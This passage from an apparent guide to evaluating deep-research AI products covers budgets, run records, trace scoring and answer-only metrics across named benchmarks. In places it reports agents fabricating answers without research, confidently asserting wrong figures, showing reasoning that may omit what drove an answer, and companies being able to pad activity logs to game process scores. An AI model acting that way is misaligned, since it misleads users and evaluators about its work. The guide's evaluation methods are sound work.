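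A short testing period helps, but alternating between products is better still. If ChatGPT runs on Monday and Gemini on Thursday, and a government changes a subsidy on Wednesday, the two products have different tasks. *When Search Agents Should Ask* recommends a short testing period for the same reason, as well as saving the raw search results, which closed products seldom provide.

Bosse and colleagues responded the same way each time a product asked for input. OpenAI's product always asked for clarification, and they always answered "You decide." They accepted Gemini's research plans without changes. ChatGPT sometimes offered two answers, and they "always picked the right one", which presumably means the one on the right-hand side, since choosing the correct one would have given ChatGPT a second chance.

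"You decide" is fair but somewhat wasteful, because asking a good question is part of a researcher's job. The alternative is a fact sheet, written in advance, from which the evaluator can answer any product that asks. In the Halvern task from the previous section, a product might ask whether sales in the Middle East count as European. Answering "no" would give away the footnote that the task is supposed to test, so the fact sheet should leave that out and the reply should be "use the files". (Products may look beyond the files anyway, since the evaluator can't enforce the instruction.)

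### Equal time, equal money or native budgets

Even with identical settings, one agent may work for four minutes and another for forty. For an as-deployed comparison, the natural choice is to let each product use its native budget, meaning whatever time and computing its company allows. A buyer who needs an answer within ten minutes might prefer to compare agents given equal time, and one who has to pay for a thousand reports a month might prefer to compare them at equal cost.

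Different limits on cost and time can produce different winners. On FutureSearch's leaderboard, GPT-5.5 at high effort and Claude Opus 4.6 at medium effort both cost $0.36 per task. GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher, 0.540 against 0.532, but took 231 seconds by FutureSearch's estimate, compared with 119. With a two-minute limit, GPT-5.5 would have to run at low effort, where it scored 0.487, below Opus's score. With a budget of ten cents per task, the best choice would be Gemini 3 Flash at low effort, which scored 0.498.

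Equal time and equal spending are both difficult to impose on a closed product. The evaluator can set a deadline, but the product may not plan around it, and stopping it early may leave no report at all. Equal spending is even harder to enforce with subscriptions, because the cost of one report depends on how many others the customer runs that month. For most purposes it makes sense to use each product's native budget and publish the time and cost next to each score, so that readers can apply their own limits.

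Setting the same low search limit for every agent penalizes those that work by searching a lot. In Chen and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 made more than 20 searches per question, while Qwen3-32B usually made one at most, so a limit of five would have constrained only GPT-5.

### The LongCat-DeepResearch comparison

The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* compared the agents using native budgets and the rivals' own apps. Meituan's team set GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 to "xhigh" effort but reported no effort level for Gemini 3.7 Flash. "Flash" is Google's label for its faster, cheaper models, so the match looks uneven.

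The team doesn't explain its choice of model or list the alternatives, so it is unclear whether the Gemini app offered a stronger model for deep research in September 2026. In January the app had offered "Pro" and "Thinking" options, depending on the subscription, so a stronger one may well have existed.

Gemini Deep Research, running on 3.7 Flash, came last on all four benchmarks and was 34 points behind ChatGPT on Meituan's in-house one. On DeepResearchBench II it scored 46.72, compared with 41.40 on the public leaderboard for an older version running on Gemini 3 Pro. The newer Flash model was therefore no handicap compared with the old Pro model. There is no similar comparison with a newer Pro model, so the last-place ranking applies only to Gemini Deep Research with 3.7 Flash.

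Claude's result on another benchmark, ResearchRubrics, has a different weakness. The overall score comes from an outside source, and Meituan didn't have a complete set of grades for individual tasks to verify it with.

The team acknowledges that such comparisons "do not isolate a model or harness component". They also studied their own system separately. The previous section gave the average scores from that study, and the table below breaks them down by benchmark.

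| Meituan's configuration | DeepResearchBench | DeepResearchBench II | ResearchRubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model, simple loop | 47.65 | 33.13 | 60.33 |
| Older model, new harness | 53.58 | 48.68 | 71.90 |
| Newer model, new harness | 55.25 | 51.35 | 79.83 |

The new harness added almost six times as much as the newer model did on DeepResearchBench II, but only about one and a half times as much on ResearchRubrics. There is therefore no single figure for how much a harness matters, even for one company's system on three fairly similar tests.

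Both harnesses had the same search and page-reading services and the same generous limits for each task: 600 model calls, 500 searches, 500 page reads and about a million output tokens. But Meituan points out that equal allowances don't mean equal use. The new harness has several planners and a separate researcher for each section of the report, so it probably did far more work than the simple loop. Some of its advantage may come from that extra work rather than from better organization. The comparison also doesn't measure how much of ChatGPT's or Claude's score comes from the harness.

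### Partial substitutes for control

Comparing a closed product with its own base model can reveal something about the product's harness. *ReportBench* (Li et al.) does this with 100 requests based on published survey papers, counting how many of each report's references also appear in the original survey. Gemini Deep Research cited 32.4 references per report, while Gemini 2.5 Pro with a search tool and a page reader cited 4.3. A smaller share of the product's references matched the survey's (14.5%, against 26.9% for the base model), but the product still had more matches per report, nearly five against about one.

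Li and colleagues allowed the base models only five tool calls because the models could handle a limited amount of text. A model that can search and open pages only five times is unlikely to cite thirty papers. The comparison shows that the product behaves very differently from a base model with that limit, but not how much of the difference comes from Google's harness or training.

OpenAI's product had the same advantage over its base model, o3, but cited fewer references, averaging 9.9 per report against 12.3. Its citations were much more reliable, though. The cited source supported 79% of its cited statements, compared with 31% of o3's. Li and colleagues suspect that OpenAI added a separate writing stage, which is plausible, but they couldn't inspect the product to check.

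With open systems, the evaluator can run every harness on the same model. *VeriTrace* (Zhao, Long and colleagues, 2026) ran three published research systems on Qwen3.5-27B, a fairly small model. The scores below are from DeepResearchBench.

| System | Model in its best published result | Best published score | Score on Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| FS-Researcher | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.94 | 48.03 |
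| EnterpriseDR | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.62 | 49.16 |
| WebWeaver | Qwen3-235B | 50.62 | 50.77 |

FS-Researcher fell from first on the published scores to last of the three on the shared model. Someone who saw only the published scores might have attributed its lead to its harness, when that lead depended heavily on Claude. Zhao and colleagues' own system, VeriTrace, beat all three on the shared model with 52.60, though they presumably had more practice getting good results from it than from the other systems.

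The new ranking isn't final either. FS-Researcher and EnterpriseDR each had only one run, and FS-Researcher beat EnterpriseDR on a second benchmark with the same shared model. Zhao and colleagues had to copy the closed products' scores from public leaderboards, because nobody outside OpenAI or Google can run those companies' harnesses with Qwen.

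## Running the products and recording what they show

Once the task, settings and scoring rules are in a dated file, the evaluator can start running the products. Nobody can repeat a run exactly, so anything the evaluator doesn't save at the time may be lost.

### The order of work

The evaluator should start with a trial run of each product on a different task, to find out where it puts its sources and activity log. After that, each real run goes like this:

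1. Open a new chat, in a new account or one with memory off. Check the mode, the model label and the connectors, and take a screenshot.
2. Attach the files, paste the request from the dated file without retyping it, and note the time.
3. Answer any questions from the script and accept the plan unchanged.
4. Leave the product alone until it finishes or reaches the time limit.
5. Save the report, the sources and the activity log before starting anything else.
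6. Complete the run record, including how the run ended.

According to Google, Gemini app users can find past reports only if the "Keep Activity" setting is on. An evaluator who turns off all history to stop one run from influencing the next could therefore lose the reports. It's safer to use a new account, leave that setting on and export each report immediately.

A simple way to alternate between products is to work in rounds, running every product once per round and shuffling the order each time. If Gemini always ran at breakfast and ChatGPT always ran in the busiest part of the afternoon, a difference in server load could look like a difference between products. (The number of rounds depends on how much the results vary, which is a statistical question for later.)

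For *DeepResearchEval*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used automated tools to collect 100 reports from each of nine products' websites. They collected most of the reports between August 19 and September 8, 2025, but collected DeepSeek's on November 10. The tasks called for up-to-date information, and DeepSeek had nine more weeks of it to find. It still came last for report quality, so the delay probably didn't affect the ranking. A similar delay for Perplexity or Grok might have, because their scores were only 0.06 points apart on a ten-point scale.

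Most of the reports labeled Claude Sonnet 4.5 are dated August 19 to 28, but Anthropic didn't release that model until September 29. Unless the dates are wrong, most of those reports came from an earlier model.

Sticking to the script is hard because OpenAI lets users follow ChatGPT's progress and interrupt at any time to change the focus or the sources. An evaluator who sees that ChatGPT is about to use the wrong table will be tempted to correct it, but the test would then measure ChatGPT with an expert's help.

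According to Anthropic's *Using Research on Claude*, Claude's Research feature needs web search to be on, and even with the Research button on, Claude may not start researching until the user asks for the tool by name. To keep the prompts identical across products, the evaluator can add a line such as "Use your research mode for this task" to the request that every product receives.

### When a run fails

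The rule for the Halvern task covered timeouts, failed uploads and outages. A few other cases come up, and the evaluator should also decide in advance how to handle those.

| What happens | Rule for an as-deployed comparison |
|---|---|
| No report within the time limit | Score zero and save whatever is on the screen |
| The product refuses | Score zero and save the wording; don't rephrase the request |
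| The product crashes | Score zero, unless the company reported an outage |
| The report is complete but won't download | Try another format, then copy the text, and grade it normally |
| The report mentions an attachment that isn't there | Grade what arrived, and fail any criterion that needs the attachment |
| The account runs out of allowance | Repeat the run when the allowance returns, since the evaluator should have checked |

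How an evaluator scores failed runs can change which product ranks first. Suppose one product scores 80 in nine runs and times out in the tenth, while another scores 75 in all ten. The first product averages 72 if the evaluator counts the timeout as zero and 80 if the evaluator leaves it out. It's best to publish the number of failures next to the average, so that readers can apply a different rule.

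The evaluator also needs to distinguish a failed run from a dropped connection. The connection to Google's developer agent can drop after 600 seconds while the research continues in the background, and Google explains how to reconnect and retrieve the results. The evaluator should record the outcome using the agent's own status, "completed" or "failed".

A download can also fail even when the research succeeds. In *Deep Research PDF export fails on ChatGPT Web*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a Pro user describes a finished report that wouldn't export to PDF. Scoring that run as zero because the file is missing would be a mistake.

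### The run record

A run record should contain enough for someone else to check what happened without access to the account.

| Field | What to write down or save |
|---|---|
| Product and mode | For example, the Gemini app or the developer agent |
| Displayed version | The label word for word, even if it is vague |
| Subscription tier | The name of the plan and the date |
| Settings | Model, effort, web search, connectors, memory, region |
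| Input | The request and the exact files |
| Exchange | Clarifying questions, replies and the plan |
| Times | Start and end, with the time zone |
| Outcome | Completed, refused, timed out or crashed |
| Cost | The charge, or the allowance before and after |
| Output | The full report, in two formats if possible |
| Sources | Titles and addresses, plus copies of the pages that matter |
| Screenshots | Settings before the run, activity log after it |

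The mode needs its own entry because one product can offer two kinds of deep research. The name "ChatGPT deep research" has been ambiguous since September 2026, when OpenAI added a second kind in the Work part of ChatGPT. The second kind has its own allowance and lets users ask for a spreadsheet or presentation.

Some version labels are much more specific than others. Google's developer agent has a dated name, "deep-research-preview-04-2026", while Google's product page for the app mentions only "Gemini 3". An evaluator should copy the label as given rather than guess which model is behind it. Even a precise label can stay the same after a change, but a vague label recorded with a date is still useful to someone who later learns when the company changed the model.

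Plan names change too. According to an editor's note in Anthropic's *Claude takes research to new places* (2025), "Max" in text from before October 30, 2026 covers what are now the Max and Ultra plans, so a record that gives the tier as "Max" without a date is ambiguous.

Some settings change automatically. According to Anthropic, turning on Claude's Research also turns on extended thinking by default. The evaluator should therefore screenshot the settings after choosing the research mode.

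### What an export leaves out

A PDF is good for preserving a report as its reader would see it. BGR's *ChatGPT Deep Research Just Got An Upgrade You Should Try* quotes OpenAI's promise, made when it introduced PDF export, that the files would keep tables, images, linked citations and sources. Markdown, a plain-text format with simple marks for headings and links, is easier to search and to give to an LLM judge, but it loses the page layout and may reduce a chart to a link that later stops working. A grader would need the PDF for the Halvern memo, which has to fit on one page.

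Neither format records the run. OpenAI describes the activity history as part of the full-screen report view, so the evaluator shouldn't assume that the download includes it. The evaluator should also save the chat, which contains the clarifying questions and the plan. Deleting the chat deletes the research too.

Gemini reports can contain interactive simulators for subscribers to Google's Ultra plan, and a static document can't reproduce them. A screen recording might be the only way to show a grader what a subscriber would see.

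The evaluator should save a copy of each page that supports an important figure, preferably on the day of the run, because a link in any format preserves only the address. If a government page lists a subsidy of €5,000 that day and €4,000 a week later, a correct report will look wrong to anyone who follows the link later.

### What each product displays

The table below lists what users can see of a run in each product. A question mark means the evaluator needs to check the product itself, which should be easy in a trial run.

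| Product | Plan | Queries | Pages visited | Reasoning summary or activity | Intermediate files | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes, editable | ? | Sources used | Live progress and activity history | ? | November 2026 |
| Gemini app | Yes, editable | ? | ? | Some record of the process | ? | March 2026 |
| Gemini agent for developers | On request | No | Addresses | Summaries, on request | Charts, with the report | November 2026 |
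| Claude | ? | ? | Cited pages | Some record of the process | ? | May 2026 |
| Grok | ? | ? | ? | Some record of the process | ? | March 2026 |
| Manus | ? | ? | ? | Some record of the process | ? | March 2026 |
| Perplexity | ? | ? | Cited pages | ? | ? | October 2026 |

A list of sources used or cited may not include every page the agent visited. An agent may open forty pages and cite twelve, and an error in its report could come from one of the other twenty-eight.

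Reasoning summaries are off by default in Google's developer agent, and Google warns that without them the evaluator may receive only the final results. Evaluators who want a trace have to turn them on before the run. Organizations with access to OpenAI's Compliance API can retrieve deep-research activity along with the conversation, which is probably a better record than screenshots.

### Turning a trace into a score

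In *MiroEval*, Ye, Hu and colleagues (2026) graded the research process as well as the reports. They tested 13 systems in March 2026, including OpenAI's, Gemini, Claude, Manus and Grok, but not Perplexity. Three were versions of MiroThinker, from MiroMind, the company behind the benchmark. All 13 did 70 text-only tasks, and ten also did 30 tasks with attachments such as images and spreadsheets.

The raw records were long and differed in form, so the team first converted each one into a sequence of steps, such as searching, reading, analysing or correcting an error. The method then works out which steps depend on which, and extracts the main findings. A judge model, GPT-5.2, grades the result on five qualities:

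- search breadth, or how wide a range of sources and subtopics the agent explores
- analytical depth, or whether it follows up what it finds
- progressive refinement, or whether it revises earlier conclusions as evidence comes in
- critical thinking, or how it deals with weak and conflicting sources
- efficiency, or whether it avoids repeated queries and reading that it never uses

These five grades make up the intrinsic score. The alignment score comes from comparing the process with the report. It covers whether the main findings reached the report, whether the report's conclusions have support in the process, and whether the agent dealt with contradictions between sources. The process score combines the two:

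$$S_{\text{process}}=\alpha\,S_{\text{intrinsic}}+(1-\alpha)\,S_{\text{alignment}}$$

The published results fit equal weights (α = 0.5). OpenAI's product, for instance, scored 72.0 and 74.1, which gives a process score of 73.1.

One task was to find which companies hire the most graduates of China's elite "985" universities. MiroThinker-H1 limited its count early on to jobs in companies. The public data turned out to be too incomplete for a reliable top ten, so it reported a list of likely major employers instead. Two other MiroThinker versions spent much of their time searching and drew conclusions that went beyond their findings. H1 got the best alignment score even though its search wasn't the widest. A grader who saw only the reports might well have preferred a confident top ten.

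The table gives some of the text-only results, as grades out of 100. The last column is the average of the scores for report quality and factual accuracy.

| System | Breadth | Efficiency | Findings that reach the report | Report's support in the process | Process score | Report score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiroThinker-H1 | 74.9 | 71.0 | 87.0 | 63.3 | 74.7 | 78.9 |
| OpenAI | 77.4 | 63.7 | 83.6 | 59.0 | 73.1 | 78.6 |
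| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.4 | 59.0 | 72.9 | 50.6 | 67.1 | 71.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.1 | 62.2 | 81.0 | 47.1 | 66.0 | 68.6 |
| Manus 1.6 Max | 62.8 | 68.8 | 75.1 | 51.3 | 64.2 | 64.0 |
| Grok | 50.9 | 64.7 | 74.6 | 42.2 | 58.3 | 61.2 |

Ye and colleagues report a correlation of 0.88 between process scores and report scores, and call process quality a reliable predictor of the outcome. But the correlation depends heavily on the four best systems. Based on the published averages, it falls to about 0.77 without the three MiroThinker systems and to about 0.6 without OpenAI's product as well. The scoring method also accounts for some of the correlation, because half of the process score comes from a comparison with the report, and OpenAI models graded both.

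These six systems rank in the same order on process scores as on report scores, so the process scores wouldn't have changed a buyer's choice. They are more useful for finding a product's weaknesses. Claude had the widest search of all 13 systems but scored only 58.8 for depth, against 67.3 for OpenAI's product. A Claude user might therefore ask for fewer topics and more detail on each.

Process scores also shouldn't decide a close comparison. On reports alone, MiroThinker-H1 was 0.3 points ahead of OpenAI's product. Its lead grew to 0.8 points in the benchmark's overall score, which gives process a weight of one third. When the team regraded six systems with Gemini models as judges, process scores rose by 17 to 21 points, and OpenAI's product fell from second to third on process.

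### What displayed reasoning can establish

A trace can contain both records of actions and a model's description of its own reasoning. When an agent opens a page, the harness carries out the tool call, so a log entry is good evidence that the agent opened the page rather than citing it from memory. If the log contains the text of Halvern's footnote, the agent received it. But a model could write "I checked the footnotes and excluded the Middle East" in a run where the agent never opened the footnote.

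Intermediate files are worth saving even when the report explains the method, because the best evidence for a calculation is a working copy that the evaluator can rerun. If the product supplies a spreadsheet with its formula for Halvern's revenue, for example, anyone can check the result.

A trace can't establish that the displayed reasoning is the computation that produced the answer. A language model produces each word through numerical operations that these products don't display. The reasoning text affects what comes next because the model takes it as input, but the answer can also depend on things the text never mentions, such as a fact learned in training. When a product displays only a summary of the reasoning, as Google's developer agent does, the evaluator can't check the summary against the full text.

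Even a reliable log of visited pages doesn't establish whether an agent took its answer from them. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, the researchers gave Gemini Deep Research 100 medical exam questions, and in 60 cases it visited a page containing both the question and the answer. But Gemini got 97 of the 100 right with web search off and 99 with it on, so it could have answered nearly all of them without those pages.

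The same researchers could say more about Tongyi DeepResearch, an open agent, because they had its complete trace, including tentative answers. They found 39 steps on this exam where a page gave away the answer. The tentative answer was right in 8% of cases just before the page appeared and in 90% just afterwards. They counted a missing answer as wrong, which lowers the first figure. The timing is strong evidence that the page caused the change, but measuring it requires a far more detailed trace than Gemini provides.

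*MiroEval* offers some evidence on how complete the traces are. No system scored above 63.3 for how well its recorded process supported its report, and most scored below 55. Ye and colleagues mention unlogged steps, implicit reasoning and hallucination as possible reasons. An evaluator therefore can't tell from a low score whether the trace is missing steps or the report contains hallucinations.

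These results concern missing support, but they don't show whether the displayed reasoning is faithful, meaning that it includes what determined the answer. Testing that requires an experiment. An evaluator can run a small one even on a closed product by changing one input and repeating the task. If the exchange rate in Halvern's files changes from $1.08 to $1.12, the right answer falls from €416.7 million to €401.8 million. A product whose answer changes accordingly is using the file, regardless of what its reasoning summary contains.

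To test the summary, the evaluator could add to the files a note in which a colleague guesses that the figure is "about 444". If the product then gives €444.4 million much more often than it did without the note, but its displayed reasoning discusses only the tables, the reasoning has left out something that affected the answer. The test needs several runs with the note and several without, which should be kept separate from the main comparison.

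### Products that show more than others

Suppose two agents run the same 30 queries, open the same 12 pages, and write the same report, but one displays every step and the other displays only five milestones. A judge that sees only these traces will probably grade the first agent higher for breadth and find more support for its report. The second might score better on efficiency, because the judge can't see its repeated queries.

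Something like this may have affected *MiroEval*. Manus and Grok had the highest efficiency grades of the ten systems from other companies, and two of the three lowest grades for breadth. These grades could mean that the two systems searched less and wasted less, or that they displayed less of what they did.

Scoring traces also gives companies an incentive to improve what their agents display. A company could get a better process score by adding a fuller, more thoughtful-sounding activity log, without changing the research. A company that grades its own agent alongside its competitors', as MiroMind did, controls what its own agent displays.

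The main score in a comparison of closed products should depend only on what every product provides, which is usually the report and its citations. The evaluator can use traces to explain a result, for instance by checking whether an agent that gave €444.4 million opened the footnote. If a product doesn't show this, the evaluator should record "not visible" rather than zero.

Disclosure can still matter to a buyer. A bank that has to justify its figures to an auditor may prefer a product with slightly worse reports but a complete activity log. The evaluator can record disclosure in a separate column, using yes-or-no questions such as whether the product lists its queries, so that readers can decide how much it matters to them.

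Evaluators can also measure some of the quality of the research from the output alone. In *TaxoBench*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) gave seven products the topics of 72 highly cited surveys of language-model research and counted how many of each survey's cited papers each product found. OpenAI's o3 found 20.9% of the papers, Gemini 15.2%, Grok 12.8% and Perplexity 6.6%.

A product can raise this figure by listing more papers, as some newer agents did in a follow-up test, so the share of listed papers that are relevant also matters. The products retrieved the original survey in 119 of the 504 runs, which may have helped them. But the method treats products the same whether or not they show their intermediate steps. An agent gets no credit for an important paper that it reads but leaves out, which seems fair because its user never learns about the paper.

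## Scoring only the final answer

Every deep-research agent returns an answer, even if it doesn't show its queries or most of the pages it read. Scoring only that answer is therefore the one method that treats all closed products alike. Whether a product provides a detailed activity log or a forty-page report does not affect its score.

This method needs a task with a definite answer and rules for scoring each report against it. In *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026), for instance, a run succeeds if its answer matches the key, allowing for alternative names and formatting.

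### Extraction, units and tolerance

The grader first has to find the answer, which a long report may give more than once. Bosse and colleagues sent each commercial product a second prompt that asked for its answer in a fixed format. They kept this request separate from the task because some products made up an answer without doing any research when they received both together. But the second prompt also caused errors. One product found 19 web addresses but put only 17 in the formatted version, and others returned an empty form after finding a solution. The team manually corrected the errors it noticed.

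When the answer is a single figure, it's simpler to have a person copy it from the report. The evaluator should decide beforehand how to score a report that contradicts itself. If the memo in the Halvern task gives €416.7 million at the top and €444.4 million in a table, the evaluator should mark it wrong, because the finance director can't tell which figure to use.

Scoring also has to account for units. "€416.7 million" and "€416,700 thousand" are the same answer, but "$450 million" gives the correct revenue in dollars when the request asked for euros.

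The tolerance is the largest error that still counts as correct. For an answer $x$, a key $k$ and a percentage tolerance $t$, the answer passes if

$$\frac{|x-k|}{k}\le t.$$

With a 1% tolerance, the Halvern key accepts any answer from €412.5 million to €420.8 million. The table compares this tolerance with the €0.1 million recommended earlier.

| Answer (€ million) | How the product got it | 1% tolerance | €0.1 million tolerance |
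|---|---|---|---|
| 416.7 | Removed the Middle East, then converted | Pass | Pass |
| 417 | The same, rounded to the nearest million | Pass | Fail |
| 414.4 | Converted first, then subtracted 30 as if it were euros | Pass | Fail |
| 444.4 | Missed the footnote | Fail | Fail |
| 486.0 | Multiplied by the exchange rate instead of dividing | Fail | Fail |

The narrower tolerance also fails "€417 million", which is fair only because the request specified one decimal place. A good way to choose a tolerance is to calculate the wrong answers that likely mistakes would produce and set the tolerance narrower than the gap between the correct answer and the nearest wrong one.

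### Partial credit for lists

When the answer is a list, an all-or-nothing mark treats a product that missed one item in twenty the same as one that missed them all. Precision and recall give partial credit. Precision is the share of the listed items that are correct, and recall is the share of the key's items that the product found. The F1 score combines them:

$$P=\frac{\text{correct items listed}}{\text{all items listed}},\qquad R=\frac{\text{correct items listed}}{\text{all items in the key}},\qquad F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

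Suppose the answer key contains eight countries and a product lists ten, six of them correctly. Its precision is 0.60, its recall is 0.75 and its F1 is 0.67. A product that listed 44 countries, including all eight in the key, would have perfect recall but a precision of 0.18 and an F1 of 0.31.

Recall alone can be enough if the list has a maximum length. For a question about a company's current projects, Bosse and colleagues might allow 15 items and require only that the three most prominent projects be among them. This avoids arguments about whether a minor project belongs in the answer key.

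*DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) is a Google benchmark that uses F1 to score responses to 900 questions, many with lists as answers. To make the answer key, reviewers researched each question without seeing the original answer, and the team resolved any disagreements or dropped the question. Gemini 2.5 Flash then judged whether each item in a response matched the key. In the results below, F1 is out of 100 and the other figures are percentages.

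| System | Exactly the right list | Nothing right | Every right item, plus wrong ones | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research | 66.1 | 10.0 | 10.3 | 81.9 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 65.2 | 14.1 | 8.1 | 79.0 |
| GPT-5 | 59.4 | 19.9 | 6.6 | 73.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.6 | 12.8 | 9.9 | 76.9 |
| o3 Deep Research | 44.2 | 20.1 | 11.7 | 66.5 |

GPT-5 beats Gemini 3 Pro on exact lists, but Gemini 3 Pro does better on F1 because it gets nothing right less often. The first column is more useful to a compliance officer who needs the complete list with no extras, while an analyst who plans to check the list anyway might prefer F1. Google's agent leads GPT-5 Pro on exact lists by less than one point, which means very little because each score has a margin of error of about three points.

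More recent systems do better. OpenRouter (2026), a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, ran 745 DeepSearchQA questions in August 2026. Its best setup, Claude Opus 5 with a search service called Parallel, gave complete answers to 77.0% of them. Google's figures cover a larger set of questions, so the results aren't strictly comparable.

### Abstentions and confident mistakes

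A plain accuracy score counts "I couldn't find a reliable figure" and a confident wrong figure as equally bad. The wrong figure is worse for a professional, who would know to look elsewhere if the agent had given no answer.

In an example from DeepSearchQA, GPT-5 Pro found the spreadsheet it needed for a question about airport punctuality, reported that it couldn't open Excel files, and stopped. Gemini Deep Research tried other sources and got the answer partly right. Gemini should score higher on that question, but a user of GPT-5 Pro would at least have known what was missing.

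In a post on the forum LessWrong about Deep Research Bench, FutureSearch (2025) recommended ChatGPT with o3 and ordinary search as the default research tool. A reader replied that a tool that finds 70% of numbers and declines the rest is pretty good, but one that invents the other 30% is "worse than useless". FutureSearch looked through the results and roughly estimated that 70% to 80% of failures on its number-finding tasks were wrong assertions, which suggests that the agents rarely gave up when they should have.

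One way to reward restraint is to subtract a penalty for each wrong answer:

$$\text{score}=\text{right answers}-\lambda\times\text{wrong answers}$$

Suppose product A gets 12 of 20 questions right and 8 wrong, while product B gets 11 right and 1 wrong and declines 8. A wins by one on plain accuracy. If each wrong answer loses $\lambda$ marks and $\lambda=1$, A scores 4 and B scores 10. A product gains from answering only if its chance of being right is above $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, which is 50% for a penalty of one mark and 75% for three. The request should state the penalty so that every product has the same reason to decline.

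Some tasks should have "no reliable figure exists" as the right answer, because only these directly test whether a product declines to give a figure when it should. Bosse and colleagues included a few. With a single shared task, a penalty adds little, and the evaluator can just report how many runs were right, wrong or declined.

### Deep Research Bench in 2025

The Deep Research Bench paper of June 2025 is the fullest early example of scoring commercial products by their final answers. Its rankings are out of date because the companies have all released newer models, but its method is still useful. People worked out the answer keys for 89 tasks in eight categories. About 40% of the tasks came from FutureSearch's work for clients, 25% from others' published research, and 35% from the team's own ideas.

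| Category | Tasks | What the agent must do | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find number | 18 | Find a known figure and a reliable source for it | 0 or 1 |
| Find dataset | 12 | Find the data needed to answer a question | Recall |
| Find original source | 11 | Trace a claim back to where it first appeared | 0 or 1 |
| Validate claim | 12 | Give the probability that a claim is true | Distance from a person's estimate |
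| Derive number | 10 | Calculate a figure from several sources | 0 or 1 |
| Gather evidence | 9 | Find the key facts on a question | Recall |
| Populate reference class | 10 | List everything that fits a description | F1 or recall |
| Compile dataset | 7 | Build a table with given columns | F1 or recall |

FutureSearch ran 12 models twice per task in a common harness with a search tool and a page reader. (Two of the 12 were the same models with thinking switched off.) It ran the 11 commercial products only once per task, on the 66 tasks without published solutions. The post sorts the products into these groups:

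| Result | Products |
|---|---|
| Clearly best | ChatGPT with o3 and ordinary web search |
| Decent | OpenAI Deep Research, Gemini Deep Research |
| Mediocre | Grok DeepSearch, Perplexity Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro with search, Claude Research, Claude 3.7 with search |
| Poor | Perplexity Deep Research, ChatGPT 4.5 with search, DeepSeek with search |

ChatGPT's ordinary search beat OpenAI's deep-research mode, and Perplexity Pro beat Perplexity Deep Research. Gemini's research mode did better than its ordinary search. Claude's did only slightly better, a difference FutureSearch attributes to noise. Bosse and colleagues suggest that people who prefer OpenAI's deep-research mode may want more background rather than greater accuracy. Background earns no credit when only the final answer is scored, so this ranking may undervalue the research modes for someone new to a subject.

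With only one run per task and about eight tasks in each category, small differences between products are unreliable. Some results also had simple causes, such as Claude's app apparently being unable to read PDFs, which were necessary or useful for several tasks. Claude 3.7 did noticeably better in FutureSearch's harness, while o3 did better in ChatGPT.

Among the models in the common harness, o3 scored 0.51 on the live web, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on scored 0.49, GPT-4.1 scored 0.42 and GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.27. Bosse and colleagues guess that a perfect agent would score only about 0.8, because some answer keys are subjective or may contain errors. They think a capable researcher with plenty of time would also reach 0.8, well above o3's score.

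### Failure types and later editions

Scoring only the final answer doesn't show why an agent failed, so Bosse and colleagues also read traces from their own agents. They used o3 to count three kinds of error in a sample of traces from six models. DeepSeek-R1 invented something in 16% of its actions, compared with 1% to 4% for the other five. GPT-4 Turbo forgot information it had already found in 36% of its actions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking on, repeated an earlier tool call in 24%.

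Of the three errors, forgetting best predicted low scores. But together they explained only about 13% of the variation in scores on data held back for testing, so failure mostly had other causes. One was stopping too soon. When asked for the best performance of a technology, Gemini 2.5 Pro came across a leaderboard and reported the top number, which was wrong. Another was gullibility. Bosse and colleagues attribute perhaps 5% to 10% of the best models' failures to inferences that a moderately intelligent person would never make.

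The benchmark has since grown to 169 tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 leads FutureSearch's June 2026 leaderboard, about 0.10 above o3. The newer Claude Opus 4.8 scores 0.05 below Opus 4.6 at the same effort level. These scores aren't comparable with those from 2025, because FutureSearch changed the tasks and the harness. The leaderboard doesn't include commercial products, so it can't show whether ChatGPT's ordinary search still beats its research mode.

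### Right and wrong for the wrong reasons

An agent can get the right answer by luck. The Halvern answer of €414.4 million passes with a 1% tolerance only because the error happens to be small. If Halvern's Middle East sales had been $100 million, the same mistake would have put the answer almost 2% off. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark can't distinguish a lucky guess from sound reasoning either.

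A model may also produce the right answer from memory. Bosse and colleagues tested this by giving each model the tasks without tools. Scores fell in most categories, but on "validate claim" tasks the models averaged 0.61 without tools and 0.62 with the live web.

The scoring formula explains part of that. If the agent's probability is $a$ and the person's is $h$, the score is

$$1-\frac{|a-h|}{\max(h,\,1-h)}.$$

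An agent that answers 50% to every claim always scores at least 0.5, so a score of 0.61 is not very impressive, with or without web access. Before using a formula like this, an evaluator should calculate the score a product would get without doing any research.

A model's description of its own knowledge is unreliable. For a forecasting benchmark, FutureSearch had to find three models' knowledge cutoffs, so it asked them about events with known dates. When it also asked the models directly for their cutoffs, two gave dates that were months off and the third never answered.

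Agents may also take the right answer from a bad source. In one run, o3 accepted a figure from a poor source even though the second search result was a much better one. If the figure had been right, o3 would have received full credit under answer-only scoring. Bosse and colleagues partly avoid this in "find number", where the agent must also quote a source at least as reliable as the one in the answer key.

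An agent can also do mostly sound work and still get the wrong answer. For one DeepSearchQA question, agents had to find which of the EU countries meeting certain conditions transported the least freight. Gemini Deep Research identified all of those countries, but it couldn't find all the tonnages, so it estimated them and got the order wrong. It scored zero, the same as an agent that had misunderstood the question. Someone trying to fix the problem would care about the difference, even if a buyer might not.

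The answer key can also be wrong. If an agent finds a satellite collision that the experts missed, the correct finding is counted as an error and lowers the agent's precision. Graders should therefore look up any unexpected answer before marking it wrong.

### Scoring claims instead of the report

LiveDRBench, a Microsoft benchmark, falls between checking one answer and grading a whole report. *Characterizing Deep Research* (Java, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2025) treats the output as a list of claims, each with supporting subclaims. In one category, the agent receives a list of measured properties and has to name the material (the claim) and the paper that reports those properties (the subclaim).

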